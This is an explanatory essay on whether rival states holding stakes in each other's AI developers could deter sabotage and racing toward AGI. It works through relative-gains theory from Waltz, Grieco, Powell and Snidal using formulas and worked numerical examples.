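# Relative gains and cross-ownership: can a financial stake in a rival's AI deter sabotage and racing?

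## Cross-ownership as a deterrent, and the objection from relative position

In debates about artificial intelligence, cross-ownership means that rival states or their citizens hold shares in, or claims on the profits of, each other's AI developers. Foreigners already own parts of many technology companies, but the AI proposals are unusual because they would let strategic adversaries, usually the United States and China, invest in each other's companies, partly to keep the peace. A government that owns part of a rival's AI company loses money when the company fails. Supporters hope that this would make governments less willing to attack each other's AI projects and less inclined to rush their own.

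The main objection comes from an argument in international relations theory that states care about their position relative to rivals, and that a state that fears domination will give up profit to stop a rival from pulling ahead. If so, a shareholding would fail to deter a state when it fears domination, which is when deterrence matters most.

Several American companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a small lead in AGI might compound into a much larger one. A government that sees itself falling behind can sabotage its rival's project or speed up its own, so a financial stake in the rival's project has to discourage both.

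### What a stake puts at risk

Suppose state B is home to an AI developer whose success would be worth V to its owners, and state A holds a stake that entitles it to a fraction s of the developer's profits. If A wrecks the project, for example with a cyberattack or by bombing the data centres, the owners together lose V, and A's share of that loss is sV. The stake therefore adds a loss of sV to the expense of the operation and any retaliation by B, and A bears that loss even if nobody catches it or proves it was responsible.

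If the stake is 20% and the firm is worth $2 trillion, A has $400 billion at risk. Both figures are plausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes opening AGI companies to investors worldwide, suggests 20% as a possible ceiling on any one country's holding. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the value of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at $2.01 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of that day. A fifth of the closing value is $350 billion, so this hypothetical deterrent would have shrunk by about $50 billion during the first day's trading.

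The value V needs care because a share price already allows for the chance of failure. An investor who thinks success would be worth $10 trillion, and gives it one chance in five, will pay about $2 trillion for the whole company (ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk). As success comes nearer, the share price rises, and so does the value of A's stake. On the eve of success, the company would be worth close to $10 trillion and A would have close to $2 trillion to lose. So the deterrent is strongest when the rival's project is nearest completion, which is also when A has most reason to fear it.

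sV overstates the fine in other ways. Sabotage may only delay a project. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a one-year delay takes about 9% off the firm's value, and A's share of that loss is about $36 billion rather than $400 billion. A might also own shares in B's other AI companies, which would gain some of the victim's customers and offset part of A's loss. Finally, A loses money only if it still owns the stake when it attacks. A government planning sabotage has a reason to sell first, though it would struggle to sell a fifth of a $2 trillion company unnoticed.

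Whether A paid full price for the shares or received them as a gift makes no difference here. By the time A thinks about sabotage, it already owns them, and the same $400 billion is at stake.

### Sabotage and racing are separate decisions

Bostrom suggests that foreign powers could invest in a project based elsewhere, and so would not have to compete with it at all costs or resort to "desperate acts of sabotage". A stake affects racing and sabotage in different ways, and it could deter one without deterring the other.

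Sabotage, meaning deliberate damage by one state to another's AI project, destroys value that A partly owns. Running a competing project needn't destroy anything, but the stake reduces how much more A gets from winning than from losing. Suppose the first developer to succeed takes a market worth $2 trillion and the loser gets nothing. Without shares, winning is worth $2 trillion more to A than losing. If A owns 20% of B's developer, it collects $400 billion even when it loses, so the difference falls to $1.6 trillion. If B also owns 20% of A's developer, A keeps only $1.6 trillion when it wins, and the difference falls to $1.2 trillion.

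That is a smaller reason to race, but still a large one. A state also gets more than money from its own project. No foreign government can withhold a home-grown AI, which is why Bostrom accepts that rivals might keep building their own even with large holdings in American firms.

A could therefore leave B's data centres alone to protect its dividends and still race at full speed. Conversely, a state that has given up its own project or fallen hopelessly behind may find sabotage more tempting than a close competitor would, because it has no other way to close the gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that countries at risk of being left behind will consider sabotage and even targeted missile strikes. If an arrangement ended the race by leaving only one project, the deterrent against sabotage would have to work on its own.

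### Absolute gains, relative gains and anarchy

So far A has considered only what it receives from an arrangement, regardless of what others receive. International relations scholars call this A's absolute gain. A's relative gain is what it receives compared with what its rival receives.

Absolute and relative gains can rank the same outcomes in opposite order. Suppose B's citizens own the other 80% of the $2 trillion developer, and A has no developer of its own. If the project succeeds, A gains $400 billion but falls $1.2 trillion behind B, which gains $1.6 trillion. If A destroys the project, neither side gains anything and they stay level. A would therefore protect the project if it cared only about its own gains, but destroy it if it cared only about the gap with B.

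If A owns a share s of B's project and the project earns V, B ends up ahead by (1 − 2s)V. This gap shrinks as the stake grows and closes only when A owns half. With a 20% stake, B is still ahead by 60% of what the project earns. Holdings in both directions shrink the gap in the same way. If B's developer is worth $2 trillion, A's is worth $1 trillion, and each side owns 20% of the other's, A ends up with $1.2 trillion and B with $1.8 trillion, which cuts the gap from $1 trillion to $600 billion.

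Neorealism is the standard explanation for why a government would care about the gap even when it could be $400 billion better off. *Reckless States and Realism* lays out the theory as developed by its founder, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz assumes that states are the main actors in a system with no higher authority over them, and that their primary motive is to survive. He deduces that states will care a great deal about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because that improves their odds of survival, though it doesn't guarantee it.

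The technical term for this missing authority is anarchy. States can still trade, sign treaties and keep embassies under anarchy, but a state in danger has no higher authority to protect it. A cheated shareholder can ordinarily go to court, and the court can enforce its ruling. If B turns on A, no court can give B orders, so A has to rely on its own strength and whatever allies it can find. On this view, states welcome profit, but they have to survive to benefit from it.

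### What a decisive lead might allow

Neorealists developed these ideas with armies, industry and trade in mind. AI raises the stakes because some people think it could create a permanent gap between rivals. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other strengths sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a more recent definition, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely.

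Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has the fullest list of what such a holder might do. It considers a scenario in which one project reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, well before anyone else. That project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy and raise an army. It might disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wants without using force. It might also block rival projects by sabotage or persuasion, and take the resources of space for itself. The note describes these possibilities as speculative. Patell and Guest's examples are closer to existing military categories: new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks, expertly designed influence operations and, at the most extreme, an escape from nuclear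 deterrence. In the worst case, which they call trampling, the leading state uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival.

Such an advantage may be impossible. Its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which Patell and Guest regard as technically very demanding. *Against racing to AGI* adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent equipped with today's systems without giving such an advantage over one whose AI is only slightly behind. But a government decides whether to sabotage a rival's project before it knows whether the advantage is possible, so its beliefs about the project are enough to make it act. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the dangers of racing to superintelligence, argues that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, well-informed states would see a competitor's project as a threat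 to their existence that called for military intervention.

### The two forms of the objection

People who say that relative gains will defeat cross-ownership can mean either of two things, and they often run them together.

They may mean that states dislike the gap itself. A government might mind being poorer than its rival as a person might mind earning less than a colleague, even if the rival could never do it any harm. This aversion can be given a dollar value. Suppose A counts every dollar by which B outruns it as a loss of fifty cents, a kind of weighting that the political scientist Joseph Grieco put into a formula. With a 20% stake in the $2 trillion firm, A receives $400 billion and deducts $600 billion for the gap. That leaves it $200 billion worse off than if neither side had anything, so it prefers sabotage. With a 30% stake, it receives $600 billion and deducts $400 billion,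 so it wants the project to succeed. A is indifferent at 25%, so this version of the objection is about how large the stake must be.

Or they may mean that states fear what the rival can do with the gap. In that case, the $1.2 trillion shortfall matters because of the military power it could buy. Bostrom notes that a large enough difference in economic growth would probably create a difference in military power too, with a decisive strategic advantage as the extreme case. A government with this fear would not mind B growing much richer if B could not use the wealth against it. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell, treats the whole concern this way: how much a state worries about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so the worry has to be explained rather than assumed.

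The distinction matters because compensation might remove the aversion without reducing the fear. If A's stake rises to 50%, A and B each receive $1 trillion, and a state that minded only the gap in money would have no objection left. But the AI still runs in B's data centres, under B's laws, and B's government can still call on it in a crisis. A larger stake increases what A collects if B behaves well, but it does not reduce the harm B could do to A. If B were strong enough to disarm A, it would also be strong enough to cancel A's shares.

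The usual case for cooperation between rivals, which rests on repetition, has a similar difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both would do better if neither cheated, players who expect to meet again can have reason to cooperate, because cheating invites later punishment. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once one side can eliminate the other. Dividends also depend on there being a next round, so a state that expects B's success to end the game will not count on being paid, however many shares it holds.

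## 1979–1990: the claim that states guard their relative position

The relative-gains objection goes back to Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism. Waltz argued that when two insecure states could both profit from a deal, they have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If the gain would be divided two to one, the state with the larger share might use its extra gain to carry out a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. Even large absolute gains for both will therefore not get them to cooperate while each fears what the other would do with its new strength.

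This can happen even when neither state is hostile. *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of theories of international cooperation by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), quotes Waltz's explanation that the obstacle may not lie in either side's character or immediate intentions. Uncertainty about the future is enough, since leaders and their aims can change. Even if B promised in good faith to spend its AI profits on pensions, A would still have to consider what B's next government might buy with them.

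Waltz's claim applies only to states that feel insecure, and it does not specify how much profit a state would give up to keep its relative position. Grieco tried to answer that question about a decade later, in a debate with scholars who thought realists had overstated how hard it is for states to cooperate.

### Cheating and repeated play

Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) mainly targeted Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod, Charles Lipson and Arthur Stein, and labelled their work "the newest liberal institutionalism". They agreed with realists that states pursue their own interests under anarchy. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) set out to show that realism's pessimism did not follow even from realism's own assumptions.

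Liberal institutionalists saw the problem with anarchy as the lack of anyone to enforce promises. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) says that states cannot cede ultimate control over their conduct to a higher sovereign, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Two states may therefore pass up a profitable deal because each expects the other to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma models this problem, and Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made repeated play its best-known solution.

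Suppose two states each earn 3 a year if both keep an agreement and 1 if both break it. A state that cheats while its partner complies earns 5, and the partner earns nothing. In a single round, cheating pays better whatever the other side does. But if the partner responds to cheating by never cooperating again, the cheater gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Cheating then pays only for a state that values next year's income at less than half of this year's.

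Institutions can make cheating easier to detect. A treaty with inspections, or a body that collects trade figures, helps each side tell whether the other is complying. A cross-ownership arrangement might do the same with audited accounts and published dividends.

This reasoning assumes that each state judges an outcome by its own payoff. Stein conceded that the assumption was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". In a note to the 1988 article, Grieco found that hard to reconcile with Stein's claim to start from the classic picture of states as intent on self-preservation and prepared to use force.

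### Anarchy without a protector

Grieco's central criticism was that the liberals saw that nobody enforces promises under anarchy, but overlooked that nobody guarantees a state's survival either. A state may therefore refuse a deal that it fully expects its partner to honour, because the partner would gain more from it. Inspections would not help, since they would only confirm the size of the partner's gain.

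A shareholding would raise the same difficulty. Even if B's developer kept honest books and paid every dividend on time, A could still object that B had grown faster.

Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists" whose fundamental goal in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". They want to avoid falling behind, not to gain the largest possible lead. Hasenclever and colleagues contrast Grieco on this point with John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that states actively seek relative gains. A state that only wants to hold its position might accept a balanced division of the profits from a stake in a rival's AI, but one that wants to get ahead would not.

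Apart from the risk of war, Grieco thought a partner that pulled ahead could use its advantage to bargain harder, first over the issue at hand and then over others, until the weaker state had little freedom of choice left. He therefore expected even friendly states to watch each other's gains.

### The sensitivity coefficient

Grieco put the argument into a formula for the value, or utility, that a state gets from an arrangement:

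U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's, so W − V is the partner's lead. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is the weight the state gives to that lead. If k is zero, the state counts only its own gain, as the liberals assumed. If k is 1, every dollar of the partner's lead cancels a dollar of the state's own gain. When the state is ahead, W − V is negative and the state's lead adds to its utility. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

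The value of k is lowest among states that have stopped expecting to fight each other, and it rises as relations come closer to war. A common enemy reduces it. Declining states tend to be more sensitive than rising ones, and all states tend to be more sensitive about security than about trade. The value of k also depends on how easily the partner could turn its gains into military strength or bargaining power.

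Most of these conditions would raise k between the United States and China if the gains came from AGI, because the two are rivals with no obvious common enemy and AGI could have military uses. Grieco also thought that k would be low where one state is so much stronger that no likely gain could change their relative positions. That would be less reassuring with AGI, because a decisive strategic advantage could overturn even a very large difference in strength.

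A large k can remove the reason to cooperate. In an invented example, a deal would give A 3 and B 5, while each state would get 1 if neither complied.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | A's utility if k = 0.5 | A's utility if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats, B complies | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Both comply | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A complies, B cheats | 0 | 7 | −3.5 | −10.5 |

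With k at 0.5, A still faces a prisoner's dilemma. It would most like to cheat while B complies, but it prefers a deal that both honour to one that both break. With k at 1.5, A would rather have no deal, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Repeating the game doesn't help, because B can only threaten to stop cooperating, and A now prefers that to a deal that both honour. The change comes at k = 1, where B's lead of 2 cancels the 2 that A would gain from cooperating.

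This result depends on the gains being unequal. If the deal gave each side 4, the gap would be zero and A would want it however large k was. A high k makes A reject lopsided deals in particular, so dividing the gains differently might make such a deal acceptable to A.

### A test on trade among allies

Grieco tested the theory in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990, reissued in 2018), a study of the Tokyo Round. The round was a set of trade negotiations held from 1973 to 1979 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that then governed most world trade. It produced six codes on obstacles to trade other than tariffs. They covered how customs officers value goods, import licences, technical standards, duties on goods that foreigners sell too cheaply, government purchasing, and subsidies together with the duties that offset them. Grieco studied how the codes worked from 1980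 to 1987.

The case was deliberately chosen as one that liberal theory should explain easily and that realism seemed poorly suited to explain. It concerned trade rather than security, and the main participants depended on each other economically and were mostly military allies. Evidence of relative-gains concerns here would therefore support realism more strongly than the same evidence from an arms negotiation.

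Some codes worked much better than others, largely because of the positions that the European Community and the United States took. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Grieco found that neither fear of cheating nor the other factors that liberals emphasised could explain the pattern: the number of participants, their level of development, how often they dealt with each other, and the size of the benefits.

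The codes on government purchasing and technical standards gave Grieco his strongest evidence. European governments stood to gain from both in absolute terms, but they resisted because they feared that the United States and Japan would gain more and pull ahead in technologically critical sectors. Grieco concluded that this was why the two agreements failed.

The other four codes provide little evidence for choosing between the theories. The most successful ones benefited everyone and caused no one a significant relative loss, so both theories would have predicted success. The subsidies agreement failed completely, but the Europeans had come to see it as bad for them in absolute as well as relative terms, so even a state that cared only about its own gains would have had reason to reject it.

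That leaves two informative cases out of six, and both depend on the motives of the same party. European manufacturers would also have had reason to lobby against foreign competition in advanced technology, whether or not their governments worried about the balance of power. Grieco's framework treats the state as a single actor, which makes lobbying hard to see. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* (1992, online 2011), a review that covers Grieco's book, Milner observed that recent work on cooperation tended to focus on the system of states as a whole.

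The study still supports the claim that governments sometimes give up profit because a competitor would profit more, and that even allies do this over advanced technology. It is less useful for judging whether a stake would deter sabotage, because the Europeans only held back from cooperation that might have enriched them and did not attack American industry. They also owned no share of American gains that would have shrunk if the codes failed.

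### How large a stake would the formula require?

The following example applies the formula to shares in a rival's companies, a case Grieco did not discuss. Suppose B's developer will earn Π if its project succeeds. A, which holds a stake s in the developer, would then get sΠ, and B would keep (1 − s)Π. If the project fails, neither gets anything.

As before, the gap in B's favour is (1 − 2s)Π, so A's utility from success is

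U = sΠ − k(1 − 2s)Π

Failure gives A a utility of zero. A therefore prefers B's success only when s is greater than k(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

s > k/(1 + 2k)

The size of the profit does not affect how well a given stake deters A, because a larger profit increases A's dividend and B's lead in the same proportion.

The same steps show how much B could give away before it, too, would rather see the project fail. If B has the same k as A, that limit is (1 + k)/(1 + 2k).

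| k | Smallest stake at which A wants success | Largest stake at which B wants success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% |

The stake A needs in B rises with k but never exceeds half, the share at which the gap between them closes. Bostrom's suggested ceiling of 20% would be enough only if k were below one third, which is low for a state that regards B as its main adversary.

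The table also shows that some division would suit both sides at every value of k, although the range of such divisions narrows as k grows. This agrees with an argument that Otto Keck, a defender of the liberal position, made against Grieco in 1993. Hasenclever and colleagues report his conclusion that concern about relative gains, unless it is a state's only concern, makes cooperation less likely only if the gains cannot be divided, the states cannot compensate each other with side payments, and they have no other issue on which to make up the difference. Duncan Snidal objected that Keck had assumed that states would not cheat. That assumption matters for cross-ownership, because the compensation consists of dividends that B has to keep paying.

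Grieco also saw side payments as a remedy. States regularly use them to win over a partner that would otherwise lose ground, and institutions can help by providing regular reviews where a state that is falling behind can ask for a correction. But by Grieco's standard, a balanced deal should roughly preserve the prior balance of capabilities. Equal profits would meet that standard only if profits were all that mattered to the balance.

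The threshold k/(1 + 2k) therefore holds only if success brings nothing but money. Suppose B's success also gives it military and political power that A values at M dollars and does not share. This adds M to B's lead, and A's threshold becomes k(1 + M/Π)/(1 + 2k). With k at 1 and profits Π of $2 trillion, power worth $1 trillion raises the required stake from 33% to 50%. If the power is worth $2 trillion, A needs 67%. At $4 trillion A would need the whole company, and above that no stake is large enough.

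Even this version assumes that A can put a value on B's power. If B's success might end A's independence, A may have no figure for M. The formula is therefore better suited to a state that merely dislikes the gap than to one that fears what B could do with it.

### Unintended consequences, and a number without a source

Robert Lieshout accepted realist premises but thought Grieco had drawn too gloomy a conclusion from them. In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), he pointed out that Grieco's formula does not match the rule Grieco stated in words. Under that rule, a state will turn down an arrangement if it believes its partner will gain more, even when its own absolute gain is large. Lieshout imagined a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to the other. The partner gains 35 more, so under the rule the first state should refuse. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which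 is above zero, so the state should accept.

Grieco introduced k to show why cooperation is harder than liberals think, but the formula makes cooperation easier than Grieco's own verbal rule does. The effect is strongest when the gap in gains is small. A state that would gain one unit less than its partner would refuse under the rule, but under the formula it would accept unless k were large enough to cancel its whole gain.

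Under the verbal rule, A would reject any stake that gave it less than half of the total, while the formula allows a smaller share. In Lieshout's example, the first state receives 29.4% of the total, just above the 29.2% that the formula requires when k is 0.7. The formula seems closer to what Grieco meant, since he accepts in the 1990 book that a large enough absolute gain can outweigh a relative loss.

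Lieshout also objected that Grieco had neglected the status quo. A state should compare a deal with what it can expect without one. It may join an alliance despite resenting that its ally gains far more, if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. It may also refuse an arrangement that would bring it more than its partner, because it is better off as it is.

The stake calculation depends on the same comparison, because it assumes that failure leaves both sides with nothing. Sabotage might instead start a conflict that costs each side $1 trillion. With k at 1 and profits of $2 trillion, the stake A needs would then fall from 33% to about 17%. The required stake would rise if A had a promising project of its own that would win if B's failed.

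Lieshout's replacement formula gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to a state's own payoff and the remaining weight, 1 − λ, to the difference between its payoff and its partner's. Apart from its allowances for probability and later payoffs, the formula ranks deals exactly as Grieco's does when k equals (1 − λ)/λ. It therefore gives the same result that Lieshout criticised, in which the state offered 25 against 60 still accepts. Lieshout more usefully explains what determines the weight on the difference. States care more about it when they are similar in power and geographically or politically close, especially if the international system is too unpredictable for them to form stable expectations. On that view, two evenly matched AI powers would need a larger stake than a pair in which one is far ahead.

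Neither version provides a way to measure the weight k. Grieco's list of conditions suggests whether k should be higher or lower, but not whether it is 0.25 or 4. The required stake differs by 27 percentage points between those values. If an observer infers a high k from a state's refusal to cooperate, k cannot then explain the refusal. Using k also makes concern about the gap part of what a state wants, although Waltz had derived that concern from what a rival might do with its gains. Robert Powell's models, from 1991 onwards, start from that danger instead of assuming the preference.

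## 1991–2003: models of when unequal gains block a deal

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) models states that care only about absolute gains, the assumption Grieco had criticised liberals for making. It then varies the conditions these states face, above all how much damage they would suffer by fighting. The same states can accept an unequal deal when war would be very damaging but refuse it when war would do little damage.

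*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this approach with the way economists study firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has a hundred competitors, and they explain its behaviour by its market. Realists and liberals had instead each assumed a different motive for states, and evidence about what states do could not easily settle which was right.

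### How a gap in income becomes a threat

A simplified version of Powell's argument, with invented numbers, has two periods. In the first, two states, A and B, can make a deal that brings A 10 and B 12. In the second, each has an income of 50, and either can attack the other. The winner of a war takes all 100, and the war costs each side c. If the two gained equally in the first period, each has an even chance of winning. Each point one gained beyond the other's total raises its chance by five percentage points.

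Solving such a game starts with the second period. If the states made the deal, B is 2 points ahead and has a 60% chance of winning a war. It expects 60 − c from war and 50 from peace, so it attacks if c is below 10.

A can work this out before it signs. If war costs 4, A would get 10 from the deal and then expect 40 − 4 from the war that followed, a total of 46. If A refuses, it gets nothing in the first period and 50 in the second, because the two states would be equally strong and neither would attack. A therefore turns down a profit of 10. If war costs 15, B can expect only 45 from attacking, so it doesn't attack. A then accepts the deal and ends up with 60.

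B may be able to use its lead to extract concessions without fighting, because when war costs 4, A would give up as much as 14 of its 50 to avoid one. B could promise beforehand not to exploit its lead, but it would later profit from breaking the promise, which makes this a commitment problem. A deal that gave each side 11 would avoid the problem because neither would pull ahead.

Powell (1996) argued that war becomes more likely as the current division of benefits diverges from the distribution of power. In the example, B has half of the income but a 60% chance of winning all of it, so it can expect to gain 10 by fighting, before costs. If the divergence is small, the gain does not cover the cost of fighting, and neither side attacks.

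### What the sensitivity coefficient might stand for

An observer who saw A refuse a gain of 10 because B would get 12 could explain the refusal with Grieco's formula by setting A's sensitivity coefficient, k, above 5. If A accepts the same deal when war costs 15, the observer has to set k below 5. Yet A wants the same thing in both cases, and its calculation has no term for B's gains.

Powell's *Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1994) suggests that Grieco's formula might be a "reduced form", a shorthand for the result of a process it leaves out. Powell doubted that Grieco saw it this way, because Grieco seemed to think that every state's utility must include a term for relative gains. Powell thought only some models needed one.

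If k is shorthand, nobody can measure it once and apply it to a new situation. A government's k in a trade negotiation would be a poor estimate of its k when a rival is close to building AGI, because the danger from the rival's lead would be different. Its k could also change within a few months if a new weapon reduced the losses from fighting a war.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. One such reason, from Grieco's earlier work, is that a partner that pulls ahead can bargain harder even if nobody expects a war. European resistance in the Tokyo Round supports this, because those governments can hardly have expected the United States or Japan to attack them. The cost of fighting therefore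 cannot be the whole explanation, although it may matter most between adversaries.

### Nuclear weapons and a decisive lead

In the example, even a state certain of victory would gain only 50 by attacking. If its losses from war exceed 50, no lead would make an attack worthwhile, so A can ignore how much B gains.

Nuclear weapons put the United States and China in roughly this position, since neither could try to conquer the other without risking losses far greater than any gain. By Powell's reasoning, this should weaken the relative-gains objection between them, because B could become much richer from AI and still be unable to use its wealth to destroy A. The objection would keep some force, because nuclear weapons are less useful against economic pressure or cyberattacks, and a government might still worry that a richer rival would win more of the disputes that are not worth a nuclear war.

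A decisive strategic advantage would restore the objection, because one side could again use force with little loss to itself. If B's AI could disarm A before A retaliated, B might be certain of winning while losing only 5. It would then get 95 from attacking, compared with 50 from peace. The losses from war that previously restrained B would fall on A alone.

A may want B's project to fail even if it is not sure that B would use it to dominate A. Suppose the project would pay A dividends of 10 if B remained peaceful. If B dominated A, A would receive no dividends, lose its income of 50 and suffer another 50 in damage. A then wants the project to succeed only if it puts the chance of domination below one in eleven, or about 9%. Doubling the dividends raises the limit to one in six, or about 17%. The stake has some effect, but A's estimate of the danger also matters a great deal, and a single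 intelligence report could easily change a government's estimate by more than eight percentage points.

The harm that using force would bring on A also affects its choices, since sabotage is itself a use of force. If B would answer the bombing of a data centre with a war disastrous for both sides, A has a strong reason not to bomb it, with or without shares. A cyberattack that B could not trace would carry much less risk for A. Between nuclear powers, a stake would therefore probably do more to deter hidden sabotage than to deter open attack.

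In Powell's model, A can prevent the gap by refusing to sign the deal, but refusing shares in B's developer would not stop B from building AI. If B gives A the shares, they reduce B's lead in income, so even a state preoccupied with its relative position should accept them. (If A pays for them, its money might help B finish sooner.) The relative-gains objection therefore applies less to whether A would accept a stake than to whether A would still attack the project once it had one.

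### Two states or many

In Powell's model, each of the two states has only the other to fear. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern about relative gains matters much less with more than two competitors.

In the same deal, A gains 10 and B gains 12. If they are the only states, A ends up 2 behind. If there is a third state, C, which takes no part and gains nothing, B and C gain an average of 6, so A is 4 ahead of the average. With ten other states, of which only B gains, the average is 1.2 and A is 8.8 ahead. A state that cared only about its relative position would refuse the deal in a world of two states and accept it in a world of three.

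C has meanwhile fallen 11 behind the average of A and B, but it can catch up by making its own deals. When there are several states, concern about relative position can therefore push them to cooperate.

Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, and saw this as an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. Concern for relative gains can create the dilemma where none existed. Suppose two states earn 4 each if both honour an agreement and 2 each if both break it, while a state that cheats alone earns 3 and leaves its partner with nothing. If they care only about their own earnings, neither wants to cheat on a partner that complies, because it would earn 3 instead of 4. But cheating also gives the cheater a lead of 3, so it is worth 3 + 3k in Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a state puts on the gap. Cheating becomes the better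 choice once k is above one third. Below that level, concern about the gap doesn't change which choice is better, which fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less in situations that were not already prisoner's dilemmas.

If one bystander joins the comparison, A prefers to cheat only if k exceeds 1. With three bystanders, A prefers to honour the agreement whatever the value of k. Honouring it puts A 3 ahead of the other states' average, because B's 4 averaged over those four states is 1. Cheating also puts A 3 ahead, but gives A a smaller payoff.

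The same averaging reduces the stake that A would need in B's AI developer. Suppose there are N states, A receives a share s of the profits, and A compares itself with the average of the others. They receive 1 − s between them, so their average is (1 − s)/(N − 1), however they divide it. Putting this into Grieco's formula shows that A wants the project to succeed if

s > k/(N − 1 + Nk)

With two states, this is the threshold k/(1 + 2k) from before.

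| k | 2 states | 3 states | 5 states | 11 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 4 | 44% | 29% | 17% | 7% |

Bostrom's suggested ceiling of 20% is below the threshold for two rivals with a k of 1, at the threshold for three equally important states, and well above it for five.

### Grieco's reply and Mosher's percentages

In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with another proof, meant to show that even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco, relative gains still have less effect as the number of states grows.

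For AI, the weight that A gives each rival matters a great deal. A simple average gives a neighbour with no AI industry the same weight as the leading power. If A gives B 90% of the weight and C 10%, and B keeps all the profits that A does not receive, then with a k of 1 A needs a stake of 31%, almost as much as the 33% it would need if C did not exist. Snidal allowed for a version of this problem, concluding that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central.

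Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two of Snidal's assumptions. Snidal assumed that states compare gains in absolute amounts, but Mosher thought they compare percentages, so that a gain of 10 matters more to a state with an income of 50 than to one with 500. Additional states also simply appear in Snidal's comparison, whereas Mosher pointed out that in practice the number of states grows when an existing state breaks up.

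An invented case shows why these changes matter. A and B each have an income of 100, and a deal would raise A's income by 10% and B's by 12%. A objects because B would gain more. If B splits into two equal halves and A makes the deal with only one of them, that half still gains 12%, but A gains only 5% because its partner is half as large. The other half gains nothing, so A's two rivals gain 6% on average, which is still more than A gains. A's objection therefore survives the increase from two states to three. Mosher concluded that relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases, and derived predictions about cooperation after break-ups such as that of the Soviet Union and mergers such as the European Union.

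Measuring gains as a percentage of each economy, instead of in dollars, makes cross-ownership slightly easier when the state receiving the dividends has the smaller economy. If A's economy is two thirds the size of B's, a 40% stake in B's AI would give both the same percentage gain, whereas equal dollar gains require 50%. The percentage measure is also closer to Grieco's own standard for a balanced deal.

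### Is an AI race the two-state case?

If the United States and China are the only countries able to lead in AI, each has good reason to compare its gains almost entirely with the other's. Other countries may be rich or supply essential equipment, but many are allied with one of the two. If a rival can draw on an ally's gains in a crisis, those gains do not make its lead less worrying. By Snidal's own reasoning, the relative-gains objection should therefore be stronger here than in most areas of international politics.

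Relative gains matter even more if AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. In Snidal's example, A can take comfort in being far ahead of C, but not if B can dominate them both. Each state then has to compare itself with the leader rather than the average, however many states there are. If AI gives only ordinary advantages in trade and industry, the comparison with other countries matters again, and A might accept being behind the United States in exchange for moving ahead of everyone else.

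Adding participants could make peace harder to reach. In the standard bargaining model of war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, showed that this result depends on there being exactly two states. With three, war can be an equilibrium even under the same conditions. So bringing other countries into an ownership scheme could reduce A's concern about B's lead but make it harder for everyone to agree on the shares.

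### When trade pays for a rival's arms

Powell's model leaves open how a state divides its new income between weapons and other uses. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models this choice for two countries that are at peace now but might come into conflict later.

In the first period, each country divides its income between consumption, savings and arms. In the second, the countries stay at peace with probability 1 − q, and each consumes what it saved. With probability q they enter a conflict, and the savings of both countries go into a common pool. Each country's share of the pool depends on how many arms it bought.

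The smaller country has less to lose in a conflict and more to win, so it spends a larger share of its income on arms and saves a smaller share. The paper describes this as preying on the larger country's prudence. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the smaller country gains more relative to its size. If the size difference is large enough, the larger country is better off refusing to trade.

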